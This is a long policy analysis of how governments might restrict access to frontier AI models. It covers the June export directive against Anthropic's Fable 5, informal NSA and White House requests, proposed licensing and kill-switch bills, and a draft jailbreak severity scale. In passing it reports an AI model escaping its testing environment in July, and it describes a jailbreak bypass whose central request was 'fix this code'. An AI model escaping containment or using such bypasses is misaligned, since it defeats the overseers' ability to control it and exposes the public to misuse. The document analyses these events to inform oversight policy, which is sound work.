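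The military provision would be a poor basis for a worldwide ban, however, because whether it applies depends on the country. It also covers only building an item into military goods, or using certain equipment or unfinished products to make them, so it would not cover a spy who uses a chatbot to break into a power company. The provision may not even apply to China, because the EU's embargo on arms sales to China comes from a 1989 political declaration by European leaders, which does not obviously meet the regulation's definition of an arms embargo.

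Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The item must be "specially designed" for covert surveillance. A model adapted to identify dissidents from intercepted messages might qualify, but an ordinary chatbot would not, even if the secret police used it for the same task.

A member state that wanted to control a model itself could use Article 9, which lets it restrict unlisted dual-use items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 to require licences for advanced chipmaking machines, most of them made by the Dutch company ASML. A member state that adopts such a measure must notify the European Commission and the other member states, and the Commission publishes it. Other member states may then require authorisation for the same item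 in some cases.

National authorities make the licensing decisions, so the Commission could not have ordered Mistral to shut foreigners out of a model, and 27 governments might have reached different conclusions about the model's risk. Companies can generally challenge these decisions in national courts. In Germany, for example, an exporter can object to BAFA's decision and then sue in an administrative court. Congress has largely closed that route in the United States under ECRA.

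### How Europe reacted to the June shutdown

Europeans lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) quoted the phrase "wake-up call" in its headline. On 14 June the European Commission said that the American controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' report on the Commission's warning (2026).

Every export control treats people abroad differently from people at home, so the Commission's complaint needs some explanation. The EU also treats some foreign countries more leniently than others. Its general authorisation EU001 lets companies send most listed items to the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and a few other partners without an individual licence. Lutnick made no such exception for allies in his first letter. His partial relaxation on 26 June then favoured listed American institutions,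 which made the complaint stronger than it had been when the models were unavailable to everyone.

HSF Kramer advised businesses to review their contracts and contingency plans in case they suddenly lost an important American model. Switching to a Chinese supplier would not remove this risk, given the talks in July about restricting overseas access. A company that had downloaded an open-weight model would be safer, since no government can switch off its copy.

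### Technology, purpose and named models

The table compares the Chinese draft and current EU law with the June directive.

| | China's October draft | EU law | June directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Technologies that meet published criteria | Listed items, but not AI models as such | Two named models |
| Foreign use of a hosted model | No licence for restricted models | Normally no licence | Licence required |
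| Sending unpublished weights abroad | Licence if the model is restricted | Normally no licence | Licence required |
| Role of purpose | Defines some entries | Can trigger a requirement for an unlisted model | Cited as a reason, but no purpose was exempt |
| Who decides | Commerce and science ministries | National authorities | Commerce Secretary |

China's draft mainly controls the technology itself when it leaves the country or comes under foreign ownership. The EU also controls listed technology, but its controls on an unlisted model depend on the buyer's purpose and destination. Lutnick's order covered hosted access more broadly than either.

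There is no public record of China or an EU government using export law to withdraw a named general-purpose model from foreign users. HSF Kramer called the June directive the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. If the ministries adopted China's draft as written, foreigners could still use its restricted models online. European regulators have acted against named chatbots to protect their own residents, as when Italy's data-protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025 over their handling of personal data.

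## What rules could replace a private letter to one company?

China's ministries published their criteria for restricting AI models and invited comments, but the US government has not done the same. Since Lutnick withdrew the June letter, American officials have influenced new releases mostly through requests and private agreements. Members of Congress have proposed bills to replace these with formal powers, but none had become law by early December 2026.

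### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. He had planned to sign a more ambitious draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

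The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. It can also choose those partners with officials. The public may wait much longer than 30 days, since the partners get the model first.

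Trump added that nothing in that section of the order authorised a mandatory licensing or "preclearance" requirement for new models. The June directive is in tension with that statement but does not breach it, because the statement covers only its own section and the order preserves departments' powers under other laws, including ECRA. Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the statement either, because the order gives companies no rights they can enforce against the government.

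In the same order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. So the administration already had a policy, on paper, of punishing misuse when Commerce restricted the model itself.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted that it set up a government-managed review before release. A White House official said that agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The framework's wording was still secret on 6 August, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an opinion article by one of the members who had questioned Lutnick. Developers can ask where their own models stand, but outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the same threshold to everyone.

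### How officials influenced later releases

In June, OpenAI said it would limit new models to "trusted partners" to comply with government requests. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had asked the company to restrict the release of GPT-5.6.

In the same July report, two people familiar with the matter said that the White House had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen its own partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had done so through a similar programme, Daybreak. One source said that a new government clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of approving access. Under the June order, the clearinghouse was instead supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair.

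A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The two accounts conflict, because the scope of a release normally includes who gets the model. The sources for both accounts spoke anonymously.

By September, OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That restriction is much narrower than withholding the whole model from foreigners.

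In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

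### The request to pause cryptography research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and to limit any future work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. This request concerned research rather than a release. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the NSA had made it weeks earlier because it feared that AI was getting close to breaking the encryption that protects the internet.

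Anthropic (2026) published the two companies' joint statement of 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They did not announce a pause or mention a request for one, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which looks like a polite objection to a pause.

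The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause, that it was unclear whether all of them had done so, and that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

### How voluntary is a request?

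Export law gave the government no obvious way to order such a pause. A licence requirement might keep a company's foreign staff away from some of the findings, but it would not stop American researchers from working on the problem in the United States. If the reports are right, officials asked for more than Commerce could have demanded by letter.

A developer that refuses still takes a risk. On 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and Lutnick sent the directive when the company did neither. Kessler made the connection explicit at the July hearing by mentioning the "tools" available to BIS. A company that gets a request from the NSA will probably wonder whether a letter from Commerce could follow, even if nobody mentions one.

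Developers do want some of this cooperation. Anthropic has promised to expand the government's early access and to take part in the clearinghouse. VandeHei described no penalty for companies that continued their cryptography research, and he praised how the government handled the problem. But he also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and he compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, some developers have agreed to delays mainly because they expected to lose an argument.

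Informal requests are quick and can protect secrets that a public order would reveal. But they are even harder to challenge than Lutnick's letter, which at least gave Legion an order to sue over. A hospital that officials leave off a list of trusted partners may never learn that anyone considered it, and a developer can't tell whether its competitors received the same request.

Some safety advocates worry that voluntary arrangements require too little of companies. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

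### A public entry on the control list

Commerce could publish a control-list entry for AI models without waiting for Congress, perhaps under the temporary 0Y521 category. The entry would set a technical threshold, such as an amount of training computation or a score on a test of how well a model breaks into computer networks without human help. BIS could also exempt most private users, as it does for hacking tools.

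A threshold based on ability would target the danger more precisely than one based on computation, but the government would have to publish enough of the test for developers to use it. The NSA's benchmarks under the June order are classified, so officials may not want to reveal what they measure. A developer could also tune a model to score just below a published limit.

An entry on the export control list would treat developers equally, but it would not settle whether hosted access is an export. It would also leave Americans, including criminals, free to use the model.

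### Audits, licences and government evaluators

Three of the four House members who questioned Lutnick in June soon backed legislation. On 23 July, Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Scott Franklin among its cosponsors, and Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican.

Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9925, would base an AI developer's duties on the developer's size. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), these duties include independent audits, incident reports, risk management plans, and model cards, which are documents describing a model. The bill would also set national standards to avoid differing state rules.

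Representative Lori Trahan, another original cosponsor, has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, her version would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations by independent organisations, and would let the government block dangerous models. It contains no binding federal safety standards and does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Unless the law defines "dangerous" precisely, a power to block models without binding standards could leave officials with as much discretion as Lutnick used in June.

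Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also rely on independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a licensing law like this, the developer would have to wait if officials took six months to decide whether a model was too dangerous. If officials could only block models, the developer could release it in the meantime.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable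 when their models took unintended actions against third parties. Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, could also limit how quickly a company's models gain new capabilities.

Hashim considers the SAFE draft the strongest of the three but says its biggest problem is timing. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Until those measures start, the Secretary might have a power much like the one Lutnick claimed in June, with clear authority from Congress but without the standards meant to guide it.

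All three proposals would put the new regulator in the department that wrote to Anthropic. Their prospects in the current Congress are poor. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The three proposals' sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January. Only the SAFE draft has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

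### Shutting down a model in an emergency

The AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu and Moran introduced the bill a day after OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the July escape from its testing environment. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that developers would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records.

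*The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article in CyberScoop, compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Attackers could try to use the switch, perhaps to shut down a model that helps run a power grid. This objection is weak for a model like Fable 5, because Anthropic could already turn it off and did so in June. It is more serious for a model that runs on a customer's own machines, where a remote switch would be a new weakness.

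The article also objects to the bill's scope. The bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it would not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. It also uses a company's revenue and computing power to measure risk, although a small developer's model might be just as dangerous.

### How the proposals compare

The table is based on the published summaries and critiques of the bills. "Not established" means that these sources don't answer the question, though the text of the bill may answer it.

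| | Control-list entry | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Exports of models that meet technical criteria | Advanced models | Release of advanced models | Internal use and release of advanced models | Emergencies involving frontier models |
| Standard for acting | Published threshold | Dangerous model, but no binding safety standards | No release without approval | Government standards, or unacceptable danger | Imminent or catastrophic risk |
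| Evidence | Measurement against the threshold | Evaluation by independent organisations | Evaluation by independent organisations | Tests by government evaluators | Not established |
| Notice and chance to fix | Published criteria, but no right to a chance to fix | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Time limit | One year under 0Y521 unless BIS extends it | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
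| Review | Very limited under ECRA | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Equal treatment | Same threshold for every developer | Original bill varied duties by size | All advanced models | All advanced models | Depends on revenue and computing power |

Notice, time limits and review would matter most to a developer in Anthropic's position. A law could allow an immediate order when harm is imminent, but require officials to explain the danger in writing and let the order lapse unless a judge extends it. Similarly, a federal judge who issues a temporary restraining order without notice to the other side can normally make it last no more than 14 days, compared with the 18 days that the June directive lasted.

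None of these proposals would have made the June decision easy. Fable 5's bypass would hardly count as an imminent or catastrophic risk if Anthropic's account is right, but it might if Sacks's is. But if officials could shut down a model for everyone, they would not have to describe a security problem as an export. They would also have to justify cutting off Americans' access, which Lutnick's letter did not require but still caused.

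### Could a jailbreak score become a legal standard?

Whoever makes such a decision needs a way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic wrote in June that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". The severity scale it is drafting with other companies would rate a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is low if existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same thing. It is high if the jailbreak could significantly speed up even an expert's work.
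- Breadth is low if the technique works only for narrow targets, and high if it works for many kinds of attack.
- Ease of weaponisation is low if an attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts, and high if the jailbreak works on the first or second try.
- Discoverability is low if finding the technique takes specialist knowledge, and high if it is already widely known online.

The criteria can conflict. In Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique offered almost no capability gain, but its central request, "fix this code", was simple enough that many people could have found it.

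Anthropic has not said how to combine the criteria into one score. As an invented example, suppose each criterion is scored from 1 to 4. A harmless jailbreak that everyone knows might score 1 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 2 for ease and 4 for discoverability. A secret jailbreak that gives an expert a powerful new attack might score 4, 2, 2 and 1. Both sets of scores add up to 9 and multiply to 16, so a regulator using either total would treat the two jailbreaks alike, although only the secret one gives an attacker anything new. A better rule would first require a minimum capability gain, then use the other criteria to decide how quickly to act.

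There is some precedent for turning a technical score into a binding rule. The payment-card industry's security standard requires merchants to pass external scans. A merchant generally fails if a scan finds a software flaw that scores 4.0 or more out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used severity scale.

Capability gain would be harder to use in law, because it depends on what other tools can do. A jailbreak that deserves a high score in June may deserve a low one in September if a Chinese company has released an equally capable model. Officials would have to repeat the comparison and lift a restriction when the gain disappeared. They would also need an independent scorer, since a developer has an interest in a low score.

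A score also would not settle the June disagreement over whether to judge a bypass by what it has been shown to do or by what else it might unlock. A legal standard could address this by requiring tests on harder tasks within a few days, and a narrow, temporary restriction might be reasonable during that time. The scale would still not help with stolen weights or with a model that escapes without a jailbreak.

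### Should the government have power to block a model?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for such a power a few days before the June letter, in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes. Amodei wrote that officials should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if a third-party assessment finds its risks unacceptable. He also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

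After the controls ended, Anthropic repeated that rules for developers should be "codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to all of them. It said that cyber defenders and others needed certainty about access to powerful models. Anthropic's promises to Commerce bind only Anthropic, but a law would also bind its competitors. That would benefit the public if those competitors are careless, but it would also favor a large company that can afford to comply.

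Amodei's test would not have resolved the June dispute by itself. Amazon was outside both Anthropic and the government, so officials could have called its report a third-party assessment. But its researchers had reported a bypass, not that the model's overall risk was unacceptable. Amazon was also a major investor in Anthropic and supplied its computing power. A law based on Amodei's proposal would have to define who may assess a model, what they must test and how much risk is too much.

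Some opponents reject any licensing of models, partly because they would rather punish misuse than control a general-purpose tool. They also worry about foreign competition. In July, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, according to CNBC. Sacks responded that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down. A licensing law would delay American companies while Moonshot continued to release models from China. Sacks had defended the June directive, but a single emergency order is easier to reconcile with this view than a permanent approval process.

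Officials might also be too cautious, because they will be blamed if they approve a model that someone uses in a serious attack, while the people who would have benefited from a useful model may never notice a three-month delay. The power to approve releases also gives officials leverage over companies they dislike, which is a serious concern after the administration's disputes with Anthropic. Independent reviewers and the same rules for every company would reduce these risks but not remove them.

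Approval before release also has a practical limit. A person close to Anthropic said that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before Amazon's researchers found the bypass. If so, a licence would not have prevented the crisis, and the government would still have needed rules for suspending a model after release.

The CyberScoop article proposes mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability as alternatives to a kill switch. These would leave release decisions with developers and give them strong reasons to be careful. But liability works poorly if the damage exceeds what a company can pay, and a test has little effect if a developer may ignore the result. Supporters of a blocking power can argue that it should exist for those cases, with a high threshold for using it.

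The objections to licensing also apply to current practice. Hashim wrote that the MONITOR Act would "in effect" formalise the administration's existing approach. If CNBC's and VandeHei's sources are right, developers already face delays and political pressure, without published criteria or a clear way to appeal. Anyone who opposes the Act because they think companies should be free to release their models therefore has reason to oppose the informal system too.
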